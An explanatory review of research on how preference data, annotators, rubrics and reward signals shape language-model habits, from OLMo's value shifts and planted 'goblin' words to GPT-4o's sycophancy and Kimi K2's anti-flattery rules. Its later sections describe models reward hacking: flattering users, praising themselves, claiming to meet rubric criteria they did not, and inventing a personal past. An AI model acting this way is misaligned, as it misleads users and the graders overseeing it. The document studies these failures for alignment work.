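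Deleting 5% of the pairs reversed the rise in harmful answers. The narrower habits hardly changed, even though the researchers removed every pair they could identify by a web address in the chosen answer (3.75% of the dataset). A correct forecast therefore doesn't prove that the pairs it was based on caused the habit. The SFT data contained a much larger group of stories similar to the fan fiction. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned the genre from that data, and that other preference pairs led it to write in that genre.

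### A planted word

Bhalla and colleagues also planted habits. In the best-known case, which alludes to a real incident at OpenAI, they used a language model to work the word "goblin" into about 5% of the SFT answers. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen answer mentioned goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Several changes to training, such as a penalty on the reward for answers about goblins, largely removed the habit.

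Goodfire says that its forecasting method also identified the goblins. The paper's experiment is better evidence that the goblins can be removed than that they can be discovered, because the researchers already knew what to look for and built their goblin detector from examples written for the purpose. A single unusual word is also much easier to detect than a vague tendency, and the detector made almost no mistakes on test examples.

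The researchers had to change the SFT data because preference pairs alone taught the habit only with harsher training that damaged the model's abilities. The theory of Shapira and colleagues predicts this, since weak training hardly changes a feature that the starting model almost never shows. A forecast based only on the difference between chosen and rejected answers could therefore predict a habit that never appears.

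### How OLMo's values changed

The MATS researchers tried to predict a model's values, which are broader than individual habits. They defined values as considerations, such as "trauma responsiveness" or "luxury", that influence a model's answers to subjective questions. Their test has 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A language model rates how strongly an answer favours each value, and the more strongly favoured value wins. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the results into a ranking of all the values.

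They applied the test to OLMo 3 7B after each stage of training:

| Stage | Change in values |
|---|---|
| Base model | Starting point, with little priority on safety |
| SFT on reasoning examples | Smaller change, towards safety |
| SFT on instructions | Large change, towards safety |
| DPO | Large change, away from safety |
| Reinforcement learning | Very little change |

The researchers suspect that values changed little in the last stage because its rewards depended only on checkable answers. The shift away from safety under DPO, measured with a different test, agrees with Goodfire's result. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked models' stances on issues such as immigration, found that SFT set most of a model's values and that preference training on standard datasets changed them little. Preference training may have had less effect there because the chosen and rejected answers in those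 datasets express similar values.

### Three ways to predict the changes

To predict the changes without training, the MATS researchers represented each preference pair as a vector and compared it with a vector for each value. They tried three representations:

- Activations: the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' activations, as in Xiao and Aranguri's method.
- Gradients: the direction in which the training loss would push the activations.
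- Text embeddings: the difference between the two answers' embeddings, as in the method of Movva and colleagues.

For activations, the calculation is

predicted shift in value v = average over pairs of [a(chosen) − a(rejected)] · v

where v is a direction derived from example answers that favour the value. A positive result doesn't mean that the value will become stronger, because all the value vectors may share a component that almost any dataset would match. The researchers therefore predicted only which values would rise or fall relative to the others.

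An earlier short paper on the project, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* by Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), reported a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes under DPO. A perfect ranking would give 1 and a random one about 0. The longer study covered more models and datasets and found mostly positive correlations. Activations worked better for DPO and text embeddings for SFT. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo on faulty code, some of its safety values fell. Activations predicted this moderately well, but embeddings failed to, presumably because the text was about ordinary programming.

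The correlations may be less impressive than they look, because in many of the test's questions the answer that most favours a safety value is a refusal. If DPO makes a model refuse less, dozens of values will fall together, and a method that detects only the change in refusals will seem to have predicted them all. According to the abstract of the short paper, as MATS published it, most of OLMo's change under DPO came from fewer refusals, and the method was probably detecting just that.

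For the longer study, the researchers wrote new questions and example answers that avoided refusals. The changes in values still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, so some broader concern for safety seems to link them. The predictions sometimes did better than refusal alone could explain. They also indicated whether refusals would rise or fall, which can't be determined from the correlation between values and refusal. Even so, the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

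### Broad habits and narrow ones

Both projects were best at predicting changes that run through a whole dataset, such as a weaker tendency to refuse. The MATS predictions were nearly the same when the researchers used only 1% of the pairs. This suggests that the signal was spread thinly over the data, and an average can easily pick up a signal like that.

A habit that is easy to forecast may still be hard to filter out. Rosser and Lee found this for most of the broad habits they studied, but not for refusal.

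Habits confined to one kind of prompt are harder to predict because they nearly vanish in an average over the dataset. Goodfire's prompt-based search can suggest candidates, such as praising physics questions, but someone still has to write a test for whether each habit appears and how strong it is.

Even a broad forecast can get the direction of change wrong if it ignores how the model already behaves. The MATS researchers trained OLMo's SFT checkpoint with DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where human annotators had usually chosen the safer answer. This should have made OLMo safer, but it became less safe. The researchers attribute this to the fact that even the chosen answers were much less safe than OLMo's own. Someone who saw only the trained model might have wrongly concluded that the annotators preferred harmful answers.

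## Testing a suspected bias on people

When a trained model's habit suggests that annotators had a certain taste, researchers can test whether people share it by recreating the annotators' task. They write two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, show them side by side to people who don't know the purpose of the study, and count how often people choose each version. If the feature makes no difference, each version should win about half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this design to show that people disliked jargon, although the training labels slightly favoured it.

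Mild preferences take many judgements to detect. In a sample of 600, chance can move the result by about four percentage points in either direction, and in a sample of 4,000 by about one and a half. If people choose one kind of response 55% of the time, training can turn that preference into a strong habit in the model, so a small study can easily miss a preference that matters.

### Overused words

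In their first study of "delve" and similar words, Juzek and Ward had too few judgements to detect a mild preference. They told ChatGPT to write some abstracts with at least three of the 21 overused words and others with none, then paired one of each. Participants in India gave 607 usable judgements on 30 pairs and slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. When an abstract opened with "delve", about 58% chose the other abstract. In the remaining pairs, about 52% chose the abstract with the overused words, which is well within the range of chance.

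Forcing words into a text can also make it worse. An abstract that has to include "surpasses" will read oddly if nothing in the research surpassed anything. For the new experiment, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward let the words occur naturally:

1. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts from 2020 to keywords.
2. Llama 3.2 Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords.
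3. The researchers discarded abstracts shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any that contained "delve" or another of the original 21 words. This left 8,710.
4. They scored the rest for overused words, paired the highest and lowest scorers for each set of keywords, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps, matched for length.

The score came from their comparison of Llama's base and instruct versions:

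score of a word = (percentage increase from base to instruct) / 1,000

"Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, an increase of about 2,800%, so each use added 2.8 points to an abstract's score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people online from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there. About 90% were from Africa. The researchers asked each person to judge 20 of the pairs and five others that checked attention and language skills. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing the attention checks, and analysed 4,039 judgements.

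| | First study | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 201, from India | 400, mostly from Africa |
| Source of the difference | ChatGPT told to use or avoid the words | Natural variation in Llama's abstracts |
| Judgements analysed | 607 | 4,039 |
| Version with more overused words | Chosen slightly less than half the time | Chosen 52.4% of the time |

The 52.4% differed significantly from an even split in a chi-square test (p < 0.01). But this test treats every judgement as independent, although the same people judged many pairs and there were only 30 pairs. The researchers also fitted a regression that accounts for both. Its estimate was also 52.4%, which they report as significantly different from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes an even split. The experiment therefore makes a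 mild preference more plausible but does not establish it.

Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the habit. By the formula for the spread of lists, a 52.4% win rate multiplies the odds of a feature by 2.6 when β = 10 and by 11 when β = 25, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. The calculation is rough because each pair differed in several words, but it suggests that other causes, such as the examples used in SFT, may have contributed.

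"Nuanced", an even harder case, had the largest increase of any word, yet people chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data. They suggest that participants recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, as may have happened with "delve". If so, testing people recruited in 2025 can't show how annotators reacted to the word before it became associated with chatbots.

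The experiment also does not show why people might prefer such words. The participants were young, averaging 30 years old, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the preference could reflect the participants' generation. It could also reflect their variety of English or the difficulty of judging an unfamiliar text quickly. Giving the same pairs to older people, or to people in Britain and the United States, would help separate these explanations.

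### Confident answers hide their errors

People may also prefer a response because one of its features misleads them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice.

In the first experiment, one group of online workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and another group rated the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because a refusal is obvious and a false claim takes effort to check. The workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals.

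For the main experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction to each prompt. The instructions were to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and unsure, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Separate groups of workers rated the quality of the answers, marked errors in them, and judged how assertive and complex they were. Because the instructions might have changed the number of real errors, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

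The workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. The gap between the workers' count and the researchers' was smaller for cautious answers. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

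An annotator who cares only about accuracy could therefore still reward overconfidence. This helps explain why expressions of uncertainty were more common among rejected texts in the labels that Zhou and colleagues examined. What a developer should change depends on why annotators reward overconfidence. If they simply like confidence, clearer guidelines might help, but if they can't see the errors, they need more time, expertise or tools for checking facts.

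Besides changing the tone, the cautious hidden instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison. They also acknowledge that their own error counts were not strictly unbiased, because they knew what they were testing.

Hosking and colleagues have weaker evidence about training. Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive at the same quality rating than Command 52B, which Cohere had trained on preference scores but without reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in size, training data and developer, and the researchers call the result preliminary. In one of their published examples, Llama 2's ordinary answer to a question about making sloe gin is far from assertive. It warns that the drink may be illegal or toxic.

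### How closely participants resemble annotators

These experiments show how recruited participants behave, but a company's annotators may behave differently. OpenAI, for example, screened its InstructGPT contractors and gave them detailed instructions. Juzek and Ward's participants judged a couple of dozen pairs and were told only to say which version they preferred overall. With months of practice, annotators might learn to ignore superficial features, or come to rely on them even more.

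Good experimental practice can make participants less like the annotators who supplied the preference data. Juzek and Ward paid about $15 an hour and excluded people who answered too fast or failed the attention checks. They suspect that rushed annotators use certain words as a quick sign of quality, and the exclusions probably removed many of the participants most likely to do this. Their result may therefore understate how much hurried annotators prefer those words. Reproducing the pressure those annotators work under would be hard to justify ethically.

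Researchers could test the effect of guidelines by giving half of the participants a company's real instructions and the other half none. If the preference appeared only with the instructions, the guidelines would be the likely cause. OpenAI's InstructGPT guidelines are public and could be used for this, but those for most later models are not. Companies also rarely say where their annotators live, how much they earn or how long they spend on each pair, so researchers have to guess whom to recruit. Finding the bias in participants therefore shows that annotators could have it, but not that the people who labelled a particular model's data did.

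### A preference for familiar text

Existing preference data record the choices of actual annotators, so they avoid the problem of substitutes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used such data in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) to investigate why chat models give repetitive answers. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one every time.

They suspect what they call typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and predictable. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To represent this, the researchers add a term to the reward:

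r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_base is the probability a base model gives to the answer, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. By the reweighting formula, RLHF then raises each base probability to the power 1 + αβ, which makes the model favour its most likely answers even more.

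To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for both correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

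These figures can't be used directly in the training formula, which takes the log-probability of the whole answer, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average is 0.0057 per unit of the total. With β = 10, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Two answers that started at 60% and 40% would end up at about 61% and 39%, instead of 94% and 6%. So even if the bias is real, it may contribute little to repetition in long answers.

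A positive α may also reflect the quality of the answers rather than a taste for the familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, relevance and grammar, and a base model probably gives a higher probability to a clear, grammatical answer. Annotators who rewarded those qualities would produce a positive α even if they had no taste for the familiar. The researchers also found that several base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability more than half the time in four datasets. GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of these, UltraFeedback, so the pattern doesn't depend on human psychology.

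The paper's remedy is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But it might work whatever caused the repetition, so its success is weak evidence about the annotators. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that some models are too varied. It also cites research that found the largest drop in diversity during SFT, before any preference training, for some models and during DPO for others.

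To test for typicality bias directly, researchers could first have independent judges rate the quality of jokes or stories. They could then ask other people to choose between texts with similar ratings, one of which is more predictable to a base model. If people still chose the more predictable text, the case for typicality bias would be much stronger.

### Do models reveal who the annotators were?

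A model's opinions can likewise suggest who its annotators were. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to US opinion survey questions with those of demographic groups. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and the models poorly represented certain groups, such as people aged 65 and over.

A match between a model's opinions and those of young, left-leaning people doesn't show that the annotators were young and left-leaning. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes RLHF as aligning a model with the preferences of a group of annotators, but the opinions could also come from pretraining text, SFT examples or guidelines on political topics. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical preference pairs could favour different values because their base models differed.

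Researchers can train models on labels from different groups to find out how much annotators' identity matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, as did Black participants compared with White participants.

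The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, repeating the comparison with seven starting models:

| Labels from | Compared with labels from | Quality tested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | Conservative participants | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points |
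| Women | Men | Toxicity | 3.4 points |

In each row, the model trained on the first group's labels did better. So the choice of annotators can affect a model, but it would be hard to infer from the model's behaviour. People within each group often disagreed, and the researchers found that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of group. For instance, keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority verdict. An outsider could easily mistake the effect of how ratings were combined for the effect of using different annotators.

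All the prompts were about gender, on which the groups might be expected to differ. Ordinary preference data offer fewer chances to express such differences, but a visible cue in the answers can be enough. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes an experiment in which answers were signed with names from different groups and the labels contained a planted bias between those groups. The starting model used each group of names equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from preference training. Models trained with DPO learned the bias in every setting tested. They also learned real annotators' biases about length and formatting in MultiPref. According to *BA-DPO*, no public dataset has both identified annotators and answers with such cues about gender or race, so nobody can yet use public data to run the test on real prejudices of this kind.

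### Traits in neutral-looking data

Annotators' traits may also pass into a model through choices that seem unrelated to those traits. Two papers from 2026 show that neutral-looking pairs can carry a hidden trait, although in both cases a model, not a person, selected the pairs. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced the selection method, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used it to transmit sycophancy.

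The method gives a teacher model an instruction s that describes the trait, and measures how much the instruction increases its preference for the answer already labelled as chosen:

score = [log p(chosen | x, s) − log p(rejected | x, s)] − [log p(chosen | x) − log p(rejected | x)]

In the second paper, the researchers used a small OLMo 2 model to score 740,000 existing preference pairs and kept 25,000 of them. A student model trained on these pairs with DPO became more sycophantic than one trained the same way on a random selection. Pairs selected this way appear unrelated to the trait, and they can affect student models of a different kind from the teacher.

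The result shows that neutral-looking data can transmit a trait, but it doesn't show that human labels do. An annotator's outlook might tilt their choices in a similar way, too slightly to notice in any single pair. Any such effect should be much more diluted, though, because annotators label whatever pairs they receive rather than searching hundreds of thousands for the 3% that best express their outlook.

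To test this on people, researchers could have two groups label the same neutral pairs, train a model on each group's labels and compare the models' opinions on unrelated topics. They would need to repeat the training several times, since small differences between two models can arise by chance. They should also divide the annotators at random and train a model on each half's labels, to see how much the models differ when the groups differ only by chance.

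### Strain while labelling

Annotators' choices may also depend on their working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged strain changes what annotators reward. They state predictions, but no data yet confirm the hypothesis.

They suggest that distressed annotators may prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and put off giving advice. Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing such an answer by δ. The overall preference becomes

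p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the preference without strain. If strain affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%. This raises the reward difference between the two answers by about 0.12. With β = 10, training would then multiply the odds of the validating answer by about 3.3.

More labels would not remove the shift if they came from people in the same conditions. Shared conditions would also make it harder to measure. If annotators work in groups of n and their judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, the amount of independent information falls by a factor of

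1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The uncertainty in the overall preference would then be about seven percentage points, more than twice the shift. Checks based on agreement and tests of the reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce would both miss the shift. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured ρ or δ for preference labelling.

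The proposal makes five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- The resulting style is strongest when users are distressed and nearly absent from neutral questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on traumatic subjects.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical advice.
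- On prompts that fall between a safety risk and a request for support, affected models offer support more often than a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns the annotators. The other four describe models, and a company could produce the same style by deliberately designing a warm chatbot. Most evidence of psychological strain also comes from content moderators, who review violent or abusive material. It is not known how often the people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions.

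Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three checkpoints of Tülu 3, but it will test only whether they can measure the style reliably. GPT-4o judged the preference pairs made for that model, so even a clear increase in the style after DPO would not be evidence of strain in human annotators.

A better test would follow the same annotators over time. If strain matters, their choices should change after they see more distressing material, even when the prompts, candidate answers and guidelines stay comparable. Assigning distressing and neutral tasks in random order would separate the effect of exposure from other changes, though deliberately distressing people would need ethical review. Companies may be able to run a first check without a new experiment, using annotator IDs, timestamps and task histories they may already have.

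## Reading flaws in rubrics and reward signals

Recruiting people to repeat the annotators' task can't reveal a flaw in what the developer asked for. If a rubric rewards the wrong thing, a careful grader, human or model, will reward it too.

### From a wish to a habit

A written criterion becomes a model's habit in four steps. The developer wants something, such as answers that are honest about doubt. Someone writes this as a criterion, perhaps "acknowledges uncertainty". A grader decides which answers meet the criterion, and may accept any that contain the word "may". The model then learns the easiest way to satisfy the grader, which could be to end every answer with the same cautious sentence.

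In the simplest case, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria the grader marks as met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose, 1 for side effects and 1 for advice to see a doctor. An answer with only the drug and the dose scores 0.8. A stock sentence about seeing a doctor raises the score to 0.9, and a list of side effects raises it to 1. If the model also adds a paragraph of irrelevant or false claims, the score stays at 1, because no criterion covers them.

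A habit can therefore come from a grader who misapplies the rubric or from a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using another model as the grader. At regular intervals, three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement had to come from the grading. The table shows how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training grader all three stronger models rejected.

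| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors, but both graders made the same kinds. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, only implied the required point, or made a related point instead.

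A better grader did not solve the other problem, that a model's answers can improve on the rubric while getting worse in other ways. When GPT-OSS-120B was the grader in training on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts if they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% if they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

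Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to criteria that depended on its being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Its answers also grew longer and made more false claims. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the model with a rebalanced rubric.

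The imbalance can begin with the instructions for writing rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a template instructing a language model to add a conciseness criterion if brevity matters, but to class it as optional. A model trained on such rubrics could become wordy even if nobody involved liked long answers.

The repair also depends on the type of flaw. *CARE* (2026), a method for updating rubrics during training, rewrites a criterion that has a loophole and adds a new one when the rubric doesn't cover a behaviour.

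### Local and diffuse habits

Annotators' shared tastes should affect most of the answers they compare, so a habit the model learns from them should appear across many kinds of prompts. A habit learned from a flawed criterion should be most common on prompts where the criterion applies, or in a product setting with its own reward. It should appear only after the developer introduces the criterion.

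These expectations can fail. A guideline that applies to every comparison can produce a habit that appears across many kinds of responses, and annotators' tastes can depend on the prompt, as when users of Chatbot Arena ask for insults.

A local habit can also come from a reward that applies everywhere. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a model grader. They added 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a set format. They then trained a small Qwen model on either instruction-following tasks or health questions, with one bias at a time.

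The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It never learned to add blessings in the instruction-following tasks or to use the set format in the health questions, although the bonus was just as large there. Wang and colleagues suspect it produced these features too rarely in those settings to discover the reward. Someone who saw blessings only in answers to health questions might wrongly conclude that the fault was in a health rubric.

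The timing of a habit can mislead in the same way. For each feature, the researchers looked at the first 60 training steps and calculated

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers

| Planted bias, instruction-following tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which the habit emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
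| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The bonus was present from the start in all three runs. Features that already accompanied good answers emerged sooner, probably because the reward for doing the task well also reinforced them. The pattern is tentative because there were only six successful runs, but it shows that a flaw can be in place for hundreds of steps before anyone can see it in the model's answers.

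### InstructGPT's hedging

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers reported that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, a habit they traced to their own guidelines. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. It then listed unknowns such as the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and added that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

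The researchers suspected that this came partly from telling annotators to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Annotators may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to score hedged answers higher.

They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing labels collected with and without the instruction. Later evidence gives it some indirect support. Annotators in several public datasets tended to reject expressions of uncertainty, which makes an instruction to reward hedging a more likely explanation than the annotators' own taste for it. But the RLHF-trained GPT-3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested tended to express certainty, so the hedging may have been limited to particular questions or model versions.

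The guideline may have been right. Annotators could have rewarded humility only on hard questions, where it was appropriate, while the data contained too few easy questions on which a hedged answer lost. In that case, the developer should keep the guideline and add easy questions.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

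OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

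A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.2 points lower than plain ones on average, while user feedback scores them 0.6 points higher. If user feedback has 10% of the weight, the combined reward gap is

0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.12

At 30% of the weight, it becomes

0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.04

Training would now encourage flattery although neither signal has changed, so an audit of the primary signal alone would find nothing wrong. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own.

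OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward also used. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on that measure. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

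According to OpenAI, the model's sycophancy came from ordinary users' votes and the weight the company gave them. An outsider could easily have blamed annotators who like agreement, or guidelines that ask for warmth. OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. It is also unclear whether the reward was new. OpenAI's first post described thumbs-up data as something it already used in training, while its second said the update added a reward based on that data. Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT researcher who had since left OpenAI, thought this was the first such reward. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*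 reproduces comments in which Lowe called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting feedback.

### Praise, self-praise and the rules against them

Developers who trained models against rubrics had to deal with flattery as well. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described its method in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For tasks without checkable answers, K2 compared its own answers in pairs, using several sets of rubrics. One set was meant to stop the model from exploiting the others, and it had two rules:

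- An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question.
- An answer must not explain why it is good or how it has fulfilled the request.

The rules suggest that Moonshot had seen these habits or expected them, but the company gives no figures for how common they were.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may make K2 sound too certain. It attributes this to two features other than the ban on opening compliments. The rubrics discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and they favour a single, direct answer when a user asks for a recommendation.

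OpenAI suspected the reverse with InstructGPT, where an instruction to reward humility may have produced needless hedging. Neither company measured the effect. Still, Moonshot's account is a reason for caution when interpreting overconfident models, because their developers may have used written rubrics that penalised hedging, whatever the annotators preferred.

A month later, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) reported similar habits in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Early in training, their model learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types and wrote a separate rubric to catch them. An answer that opened by praising the user's question, or that praised itself anywhere, now scored zero regardless of its merits.

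The published instructions tell the grader to find opening praise by isolating the first sentence and checking whether it compliments the question. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not. Read literally, the rule would miss a compliment in the second sentence, or one addressed to the user instead of the question. A model trained to score well with this grader could learn to flatter in those ways instead.

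Huang and colleagues report that the new rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. They don't report how often the model praised users or itself before and after, so their evidence is more about training stability than about those habits.

Self-praise can raise a model's reward because some graders accept an answer's claim to have met a criterion as proof that it has. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when it left out the required derivation or explanation. At one stage, all eight of its answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer separate better answers from worse ones on those prompts.

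The researchers picked out answers with such claims and had a model grade them again. This time the grader had to quote supporting text for each content criterion and could not give credit for the claim alone. The answers, criteria and weights stayed the same, so any fall in the score must come from how the grader applies the rubric.

Self-praise can also displace useful work. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model that learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the same model trained without the bonus.

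One of Huang and colleagues' successes illustrates a different risk. To make a model sound less artificial, they used a rubric that rewarded concrete, sensory details and treated any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. They then asked the original and trained models when in their lives they had felt most alive. The original model replied that it had no personal experiences and offered to help the user reflect on theirs. The trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps.

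The researchers present this as a more human style, and some users would take the question as an invitation to tell a story. But the published rubric has no criterion for being truthful about what the model is, and admitting to being an AI could easily count as artificial. A single example can't establish that the rubric caused the change, but it suggests checking the rubric if a model begins inventing a past.

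### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is the fullest public account of a company tracing a habit in its models to its own reward signal. The models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first investigated after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. By GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentions of the creatures were much more common. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* mentions users who complained of seeing the word "goblin" in almost every conversation.

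The first useful clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. A general internet fashion, or a taste shared by annotators across all kinds of conversation, should have spread the word more evenly.

This did not yet show that a reward was responsible. The Nerdy personality came with written instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which could lead to a few mentions of goblins without special training. People who choose such a personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

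OpenAI therefore examined answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. Comparing answers within a task matters because a task about a fantasy game might produce both more goblins and higher scores. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

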